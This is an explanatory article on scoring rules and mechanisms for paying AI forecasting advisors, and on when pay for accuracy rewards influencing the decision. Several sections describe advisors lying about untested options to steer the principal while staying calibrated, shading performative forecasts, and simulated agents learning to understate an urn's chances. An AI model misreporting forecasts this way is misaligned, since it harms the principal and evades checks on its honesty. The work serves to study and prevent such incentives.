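# Paying several AI advisors so that none gains by influencing the decision

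## Advisors, decisions and scores that reward honest forecasts

Information elicitation is the study of how to get honest information from the people or systems that hold it. In its best-known problem, a *principal*, the person or institution making a decision, asks one or more *advisors* to forecast how likely various outcomes are. The principal later sees what happened and rewards each advisor based on its forecast and the outcome. The theory began with weather forecasters and other human experts, but the advisors can now be AI models, and a principal can easily ask several. The principal needs to design the reward carefully, because a reward meant to encourage accuracy can also encourage other behavior, such as influencing the decision.

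Suppose a drug company has two candidate drugs, A and B, and money for one clinical trial. It asks three AI models, run by different firms, how likely each drug is to succeed in a trial. After reading the answers, it tests one drug and pays the models once it has the result. It doesn't test the other drug, so it never learns how good the forecasts for that drug were.

The statement "if the company tests A, A succeeds with probability 0.5" is a *conditional prediction*, a forecast of what will happen if the principal takes a given action. Each model makes one for each drug. The company then needs a *decision rule*, a fixed way of turning the reports into an action. For example, it might average the three models' figures for each drug and test the drug with the higher average. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) calls the decision rule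 and the payment rule together a *mechanism*. The two rules have to be considered together because an advisor's best report can depend on both.

With several advisors, the best report for one may also depend on what the others report. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) handles this with the usual notion of *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no advisor could expect a higher reward by changing only its own. Most of the theory assumes *risk neutrality*, which means an advisor cares only about its average reward. Such an advisor values a sure 50 dollars the same as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing.

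Models are now good enough at forecasting for the example to be realistic. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, put the best AI systems roughly level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots did far worse, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals. So it matters a good deal which models a principal listens to, and how much weight it gives them.

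### What it means to pay a model

"Paying" an AI model can mean several things. During training, it means giving the model a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model that read a question about a future event, gave a probability, and received minus the squared error of that probability as its reward. For replies with no readable probability, one version of the reward gave −1.0, the worst possible score, and another gave −0.25, the score that a forecast of 0.5 receives whatever happens.

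For a model already in use, the reward may be influence. If the drug company keeps a record of past forecasts, it can give the model with the better record more weight in the next decision. Luo, Pennock and Wang study principals who pool the forecasts of several language models in this way in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026). They warn that independent services may exaggerate their confidence to gain influence or rewards. In their scheme, each model attaches a stake to its forecast, and the stakes serve as the weights.

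Finally, there is ordinary money, which goes to the firm that runs the model. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Such money affects a model's forecasts only through the firm, which can train, select or instruct the model to earn more.

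These kinds of pay work in different ways, but the first question about each is which report earns the most on average. A model's "belief" here means the probability it would give if only accuracy mattered.

### Proper scoring rules

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, pointed out that a forecaster who knows how forecasts are scored may start "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyse the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he looked for a scoring method that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and found one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

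Let *q* be the advisor's belief that the drug under test will succeed, *r* the probability it reports, and *y* the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A scoring rule S(*r*, *y*) fixes the reward for every combination of report and outcome. The advisor's expected score is

*q* · S(*r*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · S(*r*, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every belief, the honest report *r* = *q* gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. A rule that pays 1 if the outcome the report called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. An advisor that gives an outcome probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 whether it reports 0.51 or 0.99, so it gains nothing by reporting its exact belief.

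Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. The Brier score, written as a reward, is

S(*r*, *y*) = −(*r* − *y*)²,

and the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what actually happened:

S(*r*, 1) = ln *r*, and S(*r*, 0) = ln(1 − *r*).

The logarithmic score goes back to a lecture that the statistician I. J. Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in 1951, published the next year. The reprint, Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, presents it as a method for encouraging accurate probability estimates. Both scores have a maximum of zero, which a perfect forecast receives. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work reverses the sign and treats the score as a penalty to be minimized, so formulas from different papers may differ in sign.

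Suppose the company tests drug A, and one model's actual estimate of A's probability of success is 0.7. The model's expected scores for four possible reports are as follows.

| Report | Brier score if A succeeds | Brier score if A fails | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | **−0.21** | **−0.611** |
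| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | minus infinity |

Raising the report from 0.7 to 0.9 gains 0.08 if the drug succeeds and loses 0.32 if it fails. Success is more likely, but not by enough: 0.7 × 0.08 is 0.056, while 0.3 × 0.32 is 0.096. The exaggeration costs 0.04 on average. For the Brier score there is a general formula, since the expected score works out as

−*q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

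The advisor controls only the second term, the squared distance between report and belief, and it makes that term vanish by being honest.

Multiplying a score by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best report unchanged. The company could therefore pay each model's firm 100 dollars plus 100 times the Brier score. The honest report of 0.7 would earn 79 dollars on average, and the report of 0.9 would earn 75.

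The two rules penalize exaggeration differently. Under the Brier score, 0.9 and 0.5 are equally bad reports for an advisor who believes 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, 0.9 is clearly worse, and a report of 1.0 risks an infinite loss. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) had to allow infinite values in their general theory of truthful reporting essentially for this one rule. Any strictly proper rule ranks a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

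Brier tried his score on ten real forecasts of rain. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his penalty is twice the one above and runs from 0 to 2. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

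A scoring rule can easily be improper by accident, and one commonly used to train language models is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that a standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it adds a proper score for the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model trained without that addition answers "succeeds" or "fails" at random, according to its own probabilities. If success really has probability 0.7 and the model answers "succeeds" 70 per cent of the time, it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If it always answers "succeeds", it is right with probability 0.70. The reward therefore pushes all the probability onto one answer, as *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training models to choose among fixed options, also explains. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way should end up overconfident.

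Both papers discuss a simple fix, which is to subtract from the reward the probability that the model gave to the answer it drew. A wrong answer is then penalized more if the model was confident in it, and a correct answer earns less if the model was already sure of it. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that the average training update under this reward is exactly half the update from improving the Brier score directly.

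Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, stresses that propriety also depends on risk neutrality. In the dollar version of the example, a report of 0.7 pays 91 dollars if the drug succeeds and 51 if it fails, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. A cautious firm might well accept 4 dollars less on average to avoid the gamble, and have its model shade every forecast towards 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so risk neutrality is a fairly natural assumption there.

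### The expected score of an honest forecast

An honest report removes the second term of the Brier formula, but the first term, −*q*(1 − *q*), remains. That term depends only on the event, so an honest and well-informed advisor expects a lower score when the event is harder to predict. It expects −0.25 for a drug with a 50 per cent chance of success and −0.09 for a drug with a 90 per cent chance. In the dollar version, the expected payments are $75 and $91. The logarithmic score follows the same pattern, with expected scores of −0.693 and −0.325.

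An honest advisor's expected Brier score depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on how likely the drug is to succeed. A drug with a 10 per cent chance of success gives the same expected score, −0.09, as one with a 90 per cent chance, because a likely failure is as easy to forecast as an equally likely success.

The difference can even outweigh the quality of the forecast. An advisor that reports 0.6 for a drug whose true chance is 90 per cent has an expected score of −0.18, which is better than the −0.25 expected from a perfect forecast for a drug with an even chance.

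Every strictly proper scoring rule has this feature. The expected score of an honest advisor with belief *q*, written G(*q*), can be drawn as a curve over all beliefs from 0 to 1. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove that, under mild conditions, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a curve G that is strictly convex, meaning it bends upwards everywhere. They build on results by John McCarthy (1956) and Leonard Savage (1971).

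This is because an advisor's report fixes two payments, one for success and one for failure, so its expected payment is a straight line in the probability of success. For an honest report to be best, that line must touch the curve at the belief equal to the report and run below it everywhere else. Under the Brier score, the line for a report of 0.9 touches the curve at *q* = 0.9, at a height of −0.09. At *q* = 0.7, the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the amount the advisor lost by exaggerating in the table.

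The curve must bend for the score to reward honesty. If it were flat, the line for any report would lie along the whole curve, and a lying advisor would have the same expected score as an honest one. Because the curve bends, an honest advisor's expected score is higher for some events than for others. Under a rule that treats success and failure alike, it is lowest at a probability of 0.5 and rises towards both ends. Hudson states more generally that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme. A rule that treats success and failure differently can have its lowest point elsewhere, but its curve still bends.

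Gneiting and Raftery warn that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since weather is more predictable in some seasons and places than in others. Meteorologists often correct for difficulty with a "skill score", which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Such corrected scores are generally not proper, even when the original score is, though for the Brier score the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

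The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters has the same problem. The human baseline on ForecastBench dates from a single round in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports forecasters' worry that adjusting Brier scores for difficulty adds further uncertainty. Wilson's head-to-head comparison of bots and professionals is easier to interpret.

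The drug company avoids the problem when it ranks its three advisors, because the same trial determines all their scores. But the advisors' expected pay still depends on which drug the company tests, and their reports influence that choice.

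## How pay for accuracy becomes a reason to influence the decision

An advisor's report can raise its pay in two ways. It can be a more accurate forecast, or it can lead the company to test a drug whose trial pays the advisor better. Frongillo and Kash give a formula for the expected score that contains both effects. Let *r* be the advisor's whole report, with a forecast *r*ₐ for each action *a*. Let *q*ₐ be the advisor's belief that the action would succeed, and *D*ₐ(*r*) the probability that the decision rule picks that action after this report. The expected score is the sum, over all actions, of

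*D*ₐ(*r*) · [*q*ₐ · S(*r*ₐ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₐ) · S(*r*ₐ, 0)].

The part in square brackets is the ordinary expected score of a forecast, and under a proper scoring rule an advisor maximizes it by reporting honestly. But the report also appears in *D*ₐ(*r*), so it can affect which action the company takes, and an advisor may gain more by changing that action than it loses by reporting dishonestly.

### Defining the incentive to influence

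The expected Brier score has two parts, one for how unpredictable the outcome is and one for the forecast's error. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that every proper score splits in the same way.

An advisor has an *incentive to influence* the decision if its expected reward depends on which action the principal takes, even when the quality of its forecast stays the same. The size of the incentive is the difference in expected reward between two actions when the forecast error is held fixed, at zero for instance. Suppose a model assigns a success probability of 0.5 to drug A and 0.25 to drug B. With no forecast error, its expected Brier score is −0.25 if the company tests A and −0.1875 if the company tests B. The model therefore has an incentive of 0.0625, or $6.25 in the dollar version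 of the score, to get the company to test B.

If the principal pools several forecasts, the same test applies to an advisor's weight in the pool. The test is whether more weight would bring the advisor more reward for a forecast of the same quality.

Good advice changes decisions, so having influence is different from having an incentive to influence. Suppose the company is leaning towards drug B, but tests A instead after a model correctly reports that B damages the liver. If an equally good forecast earns the same expected reward on either drug, the model had no incentive to change the decision, even though it did. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, makes a similar distinction for paid written advice, which should affect the decision but should not help write the "answer key" that determines its author's pay. This separation breaks down when the principal follows the advice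 and sees only the outcome of the action it took, because the report then also determines which outcome the principal will use to score it.

A forecaster that cares only about accuracy can have an incentive to influence the decision. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, traffic jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. The forecaster can send all the drivers to Route B by forecasting a terrible jam on Route A. Its honest forecast for Route B then scores well, and its false forecast never lowers its score because nobody drives on Route A.

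An advisor that seeks more weight also has a reason to influence the decision. Suppose the company pays each model's firm in proportion to the model's weight in the average forecast. A firm would then earn more from a higher weight even if its model's forecasts got no better. Whether it can act on this incentive depends on how the company sets the weights. If only accuracy can raise a weight, the firm still does best by making its model accurate.

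Some advisors have a stake in the decision that the principal did not create. For example, the maker of drug B might run one of the models. Della Penna represents such a stake by adding the advisor's own interest in the decision to its payment, and mentions vendors who want to win a contract and employees who prefer one project. The maker of B gains if the company tests B, even if the company's scoring rule pays equally well for both drugs. The company therefore cannot rule out an incentive to influence the decision by looking only at its scoring rule.

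An advisor that can affect the outcome raises a different problem. Suppose the company has already decided to test A, and the model that made the forecast also helps to run the trial. It could forecast certain failure, ruin the trial and collect a perfect score. The model has an incentive to change the outcome, but because the decision is already fixed, this doesn't count as an incentive to influence the decision under the definition above. The company has to deal with it separately, for instance by keeping its forecasters away from its trials. Much of the classical theory sets this possibility aside. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could affect the event.

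### A lie that costs the advisor nothing

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard example of an incentive to influence a decision in 2010, and Hudson retells it. A principal has two options and wants to maximize the chance of success. Option 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25. The principal asks one advisor about both, takes the option with the higher forecast, and pays the advisor by the logarithmic score. The table shows the results for four possible reports under this score and, for comparison, the Brier score.

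| Forecast for option 1 | Forecast for option 2 | Option taken | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | 1 | −0.693 | −0.250 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | 2 | −0.562 | −0.188 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 (honest) | 2 | −0.562 | −0.188 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.51 | 2 | −0.703 | −0.255 | 0.25 |

An honest advisor's expected pay is 0.5 · ln 0.5 + 0.5 · ln 0.5, which is −0.693. If it reports a 0.2 chance of success for option 1, the principal takes option 2, and the advisor's expected pay is 0.25 · ln 0.25 + 0.75 · ln 0.75, which is −0.562. The lie raises the advisor's expected pay by 0.131 and halves the principal's chance of success.

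The false forecast doesn't reduce the advisor's pay because the principal never tries option 1. The advisor can report any figure below 0.25 for option 1 and earn the same. Overstating option 2 is not profitable, because the advisor would have to report more than 0.5 for it and the principal would then score that forecast. Even a report of 0.51 earns the advisor less than honesty would, as the last row shows.

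The principal will have trouble detecting this from the advisor's record. Suppose it faces the same kind of choice a hundred times with the same lying advisor. It takes option 2 every time, with a forecast of 0.25, and succeeds about 25 times. Every forecast it can check looks well calibrated, and the average Brier score is about −0.19, whereas an honest advisor would have averaged −0.25. Boeken and colleagues call a set of conditional predictions *observationally correct* if it is right about the actions the principal might take after seeing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the others. The lying advisor's forecasts are observationally correct but not counterfactually correct, and the principal can check only observational correctness against outcomes.

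The advisor's gain may be tiny compared with the principal's loss. Suppose a successful trial is worth $10 million to the drug company, and the company pays the model's firm by the dollar version of the Brier score. The lie costs the company $2.5 million on average and earns the firm $6.25. Scaling down the score would not help, because the same report would still earn the firm the most.

The advisor's preference sometimes suits the principal. If the two options had chances of success of 0.9 and 0.5, the more predictable option would also be the better one. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the advisor prefers the worse of two options exactly when their chances of success add up to less than 1. Any two long shots meet this condition, so if a company is choosing among several long shots, its advisor would prefer that it back the least promising one.

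Under other decision rules, the advisor may even lie about the action that the principal takes. Suppose drug B is much cheaper to test, so the company tests B whenever its forecast reaches 0.3, and otherwise tests A. With the same true chances, an honest model reports 0.25 for B, the company tests A, and the model's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the model instead reports 0.3 for B, the company tests B, and the model's expected score rises to −0.19, even after losing 0.0025 for the error. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if the principal may respond to forecasts in any way at all, no ordinary score that depends on the forecast can guarantee honesty, even about the action taken.

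### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm also proved that their example does not depend on the logarithmic score. They showed that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper for a principal who consults one advisor and always takes the action whose forecast looks best. With a single advisor, a score is quasi-strictly proper if the advisor's best reports always lead to the principal's preferred action and forecast that action honestly, and the advisor gains nothing by lying about the other actions.

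A score is *symmetric* if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change what a forecast earns. A 0.8 forecast of success must earn the same when success follows as a 0.2 forecast earns when failure follows. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric.

With two possible outcomes, an honest advisor's expected score under any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule is lowest when the chance of success is 0.5. The advisor in the example therefore has a higher expected score when the principal takes option 2, and it can bring about that choice without any penalty.

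An asymmetric score can solve the problem. Suppose the principal pays the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the chosen option succeeds. The advisor's expected pay becomes

*q*² − (*r* − *q*)².

The first term now rises with the chance of success. In the example, an honest advisor expects to earn 0.25, but only 0.0625 if it lies to get the principal to take option 2. Honesty earns more because the bonus gives the advisor the same preference between the options as the principal has.

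The principal has to state that preference in advance, which is easy if it cares only about success or failure. But a drug trial might also reveal a side effect, show that the drug helps only some patients, or run years late, and the company would have to put a value on each outcome. If it gets a value wrong, the advisor has a reason to steer towards the outcomes that the company overvalued. Hudson gives this as the main reason for wanting a symmetric score, which lets the principal look at the forecasts and choose without first writing down its preferences over all outcomes. Hudson adds that paying by results can fail if an outcome changes the principal's preferences or its ability to report them honestly.

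Boeken and colleagues describe a more general version of the bonus. The principal values the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, pays the advisor according to that value, and adds a small proper score. The score must be too small to make up for what the advisor loses from a worse decision, so the principal must know a minimum difference in expected value between any two actions. If two drugs might differ by as little as 0.01, the reward for accuracy can be at most about a hundredth of the reward for results.

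Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal picks the action deterministically, no proper score, even an asymmetric one, can strictly reward honesty about the actions that the principal does not take. At best, a score can remove any gain from lying about them.

An advisor that chooses which outcomes to report can mislead the principal without giving a single false probability. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, describe a choice between keeping an old software system and installing a new one. The new system has a 75 per cent chance of working and the old one 70 per cent, so a report that mentions only "works" and "fails" makes the new system look better. But the new system also has a 20 per cent chance of a major failure, against 5 per cent for the old one, and a principal who knew this would keep the old system. Hudson and colleagues prove that no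 score can in general get a single advisor to choose the right level of detail. The simplest description must earn the highest score for the advisor to give it when it is sufficient, but the advisor can then also give it when it leaves out something important.

According to Hudson and colleagues, later work on single advisors found partial workarounds, including having the principal decide partly at random. Scoring several advisors against each other is another way to avoid the problem.

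### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The company could avoid comparing forecasts for different drugs by asking only whether its next trial will succeed. The forecast may change the outcome it predicts, since a confident forecast might attract better doctors to the trial. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts *performative*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field that grew from this work, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about.

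Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a model. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that appear after people act on its predictions. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest expected loss when each model is judged on the data that its own predictions lead to. A single probability forecast under a strictly proper score is stable exactly when it is still correct after it has had its effect. An optimal forecast can be incorrect, because some errors make the outcome easier to predict.

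Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out how large the error can be. In one of Chan's two models, the chance of an event drifts towards the forecast. If the chance was *p* before the forecast and the forecaster reports *r*, the new chance is

α*r* + (1 − α)*p*,

where α measures the strength of the drift. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and α is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.7, the chance stays at 0.7 and the expected Brier score is −0.21. The best report is 0.8, which raises the chance to 0.725. The forecast is then wrong by 0.075, but the expected score is −0.205, because the event has become more predictable. With α at 0.5, the best report is 1.

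In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the chance back towards 0.5, as when supporters of an election favorite stay home because the result looks certain. The forecaster then does best by giving a less confident forecast than it should. Chan proves that under both models, and for any strictly proper score, a small lie is profitable unless the original chance is 0, 0.5 or 1.

This remains true if the principal audits the forecaster and fines it for misreporting, with an expected fine that grows with the square of the lie's size. In the example, a fine can lower the best report from 0.8 to 0.75, and larger fines bring it closer to 0.7, but no finite fine makes it exactly 0.7. Chan proposes paying a flat fee, so that the fine is the only part of the reward the forecaster can affect. This requires an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the truth, and Chan admits it is unclear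 how to fine an algorithm.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem also arises outside Chan's models. It counts a report as honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning that it matches the forecaster's belief about the outcome once the report is out. For every strictly proper score, there are cases with exactly one fixed point where some other report earns more. If the relation between forecast and outcome is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably broad distribution, then with probability 1 the report that earns the most is not a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

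A forecaster paid for accuracy can gain by moving its report slightly away from a fixed point. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the move, while the effect on the outcome, and so on its predictability, is proportional to the move itself. If the move is small enough and in the right direction, the gain from a more predictable outcome is larger than the penalty.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, for the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example from Chan's model, the gap equals this limit, which is 0.25 times 0.3, or 0.075. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen relations between forecast and outcome, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

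If there are only two outcomes and the influence has a known limit, a different proper score can make the error as small as the principal likes. But the stakes then become very uneven. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

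Even a perfectly accurate forecast may be harmful. Suppose a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the forecast in such a way that three forecasts would be accurate once published: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same on average, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to choose 0.1, which would probably leave the bank standing.

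In other cases, no correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues imagine that a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half, and that distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above one half is then wrong because no outbreak follows, and any forecast of one half or less is wrong because an outbreak does follow. Conditional predictions, which give the outcome of each possible action, solve this problem. "A large outbreak without distancing, and none with it" is correct whatever the government does. The forecaster can't change the outcome of a given action this way, but it can still influence which action the government takes.

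## Scores that do not depend on which decision is taken

A principal can remove the incentive to influence its decision by making an advisor's expected reward the same for every action. It can do this by choosing partly at random, by scoring forecasts against something other than the result of its decision, or by paying only when it hasn't read the advice. It can also let the advisor care about the decision but give it the principal's preferences, though all of these methods have drawbacks.

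### Choosing at random and dividing by the probability

Suppose the drug company commits to a lottery that tests the drug with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other drug with probability 0.1. The lottery alone doesn't make a model honest. Take drugs A and B with true chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25. An honest model's expected Brier score is 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−0.1875), or −0.244. If the model instead reports 0.2 for A, B becomes the drug tested with probability 0.9, and the model's expected score rises to −0.203, even though the company will sometimes test A and penalize the false forecast.

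Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. Let *d*ₐ be the probability that the lottery gives to action *a*, and S any strictly proper scoring rule. If the company takes action *a*, the advisor receives S(*r*ₐ, *y*)/*d*ₐ. Its expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of

*d*ₐ · (1/*d*ₐ) · [*q*ₐ · S(*r*ₐ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₐ) · S(*r*ₐ, 0)].

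The probabilities cancel, so the advisor expects the same total score as if the company tested every drug and scored every forecast. In the example, an honest advisor expects −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, while one that reports 0.2 for A expects −0.5275. The false report lowers the expected score by 0.09, the square of the gap between the report and the advisor's belief. The loss would be the same under any other lottery that could pick either drug. The advisor's report still affects the decision, but the advisor gains nothing from that influence.

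The lottery must give every action some chance, a property called *full support*. Chen and colleagues prove that without full support, no score can strictly reward honesty about all the actions. Suppose the company will certainly not test B, and two models agree about A but disagree about B. No trial will show which is right about B, so any given report earns both models the same on average. If one model's honest report earns more than the other's, both models earn more by giving that report. If the two reports earn the same, neither model earns less by giving the other's report. The proof extends Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result to every decision rule that sometimes rules out an action.

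The company wants to make the chance of testing the worse drug very small. The table shows what happens when it does, assuming an honest model and the dollar version of the Brier score ($100 plus 100 times the score, all divided by the probability). A successful trial is again worth $10 million.

| Chance of testing B | Chance of a successful trial | Expected loss from sometimes testing B | Model's average pay | Standard deviation of pay | Pay if the company tests B and it fails |
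|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | $1,250,000 | $156.25 | $31 | $187.50 |
| 10% | 0.475 | $250,000 | $156.25 | $229 | $937.50 |
| 1% | 0.4975 | $25,000 | $156.25 | $830 | $9,375 |

If the company tests the worse drug, B, with a 1 per cent chance, it must multiply the model's pay by a hundred when it does. The average pay doesn't change, so a risk-neutral advisor wouldn't mind, but a cautious firm would. A model in training would learn about its forecasts for B from, on average, one large and noisy reward in every hundred decisions. Chen and colleagues show that the principal's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of the least likely option approaches zero.

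They also show how to fit the lottery to a budget. For each action, the company works out the most it could owe before the division, and divides that by its budget to get the smallest probability it can give that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action it prefers. Suppose it pays only for improvements on a starting forecast of 0.5, and the final forecast for B is 0.25. The improvement is worth at most $18.75, so a budget of $500 requires at least a 3.75 per cent chance of testing B. A budget of $5,000 would lower that minimum to 0.375 per cent.

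The scheme also depends on the company obeying the lottery after reading the forecasts. If the lottery picks B, the company has to spend its only trial on a drug that all its advisors have said is worse. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior". If the advisors expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, they again have an incentive to influence the decision. In *Decision Markets Implementations* (Wang, 2023), the principal is a doctor choosing between two treatments, and deliberately giving a patient the worse one appears unethical.

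### Decision markets

Paying every advisor a full score also costs more with each advisor added. In a *decision market*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, the advisors report one after another. Each sees the previous report and is paid the score of its own report minus the score of the previous one. Suppose the forecast for drug A starts at 0.5, one advisor raises it to 0.6 and the next raises it to 0.7. If A succeeds, the first advisor earns 0.09 and the second 0.07. The total of 0.16 is the difference in score between 0.7 and 0.5, so it doesn't depend on how many advisors report in between.

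Hanson suggested cancelling the payments for actions that the principal doesn't take. This creates a different incentive to influence the decision. The unpredictability of the outcome lowers both scores equally, so it disappears from the difference, and an advisor with belief *q* who replaces the forecast *r*₀ with *r* expects to earn

(*r*₀ − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)².

An advisor benefits most when the principal takes the action the previous report was most wrong about, because that is where the advisor can improve on the report the most.

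In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An advisor believes the correct chances are 70 and 80 per cent. If it reports this, the manager hires B, and the advisor earns nothing because the forecast for B was already correct. If it pretends that B's chance is below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and the advisor expects to earn 0.01.

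An advisor can also profit by exaggerating. Othman and Sandholm consider a market that gives two options chances of success of 0.8 and 0.3, and an advisor who believes the second figure should be 0.75. By reporting 0.81 for the second option, the advisor gets the principal to choose it and expects to earn about 0.20 under the Brier score. A later advisor with the same beliefs earns nothing by correcting the 0.81 to 0.75, because the principal would then choose the first option, whose forecast that advisor already agrees with.

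If the principal randomises its decision but uses the wrong score, an advisor can gain by making correct forecasts less accurate. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a principal who picks each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast, and gives a score that makes a single advisor honest under this rule. But suppose the principal uses the same score to pay several advisors in a market that already has the correct forecasts, 0.8 and 0.7. An advisor who agrees with both forecasts does best by changing each to 0.75, for an expected gain of 0.005. The principal can then no longer tell which action is better, and the next advisor has no reason to undo the change. Dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action prevents this, because an advisor's expected reward is then the sum of its improvements to the forecasts for all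 the actions.

This guarantee covers each report separately, so an advisor that reports twice may still mislead the others with its first report and earn money by correcting them with its second.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets with simple learning agents. A principal chose between two urns and wanted a "red" urn, in which two thirds of the balls were red. In a "blue" urn, only one third were. Each agent drew a ball from one urn, saw the previous report and gave a new probability that each urn was red. The principal picked the urn with the higher final forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other urn 10 per cent of the time. It paid each agent the amount by which its report improved the logarithmic score, divided by the probability of picking the urn that was chosen. The agents started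 with random parameters and gradually adjusted them to earn more.

Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents all learned to make final forecasts very close to those of an ideal reasoner who had seen every ball. A single agent that saw all the balls ended up about as accurate but, unlike the groups, needed longer training when there were more balls. The principal found fewer red urns than the ideal reasoner would have, because of the lottery.

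Wang and Pfeiffer then had the principal always pick the urn with the higher forecast. In most runs with a single agent, the agent still learned to report honestly, although lying would have earned more. In other runs, an agent that drew a red ball from one urn learned to understate the other urn's chances, so that the principal would pick the urn the agent had drawn from. No agent learned the corresponding lie after drawing a blue ball. That lie has to be much larger to change the choice, and a smaller one only loses money, so an agent that improves by small steps doesn't find it.

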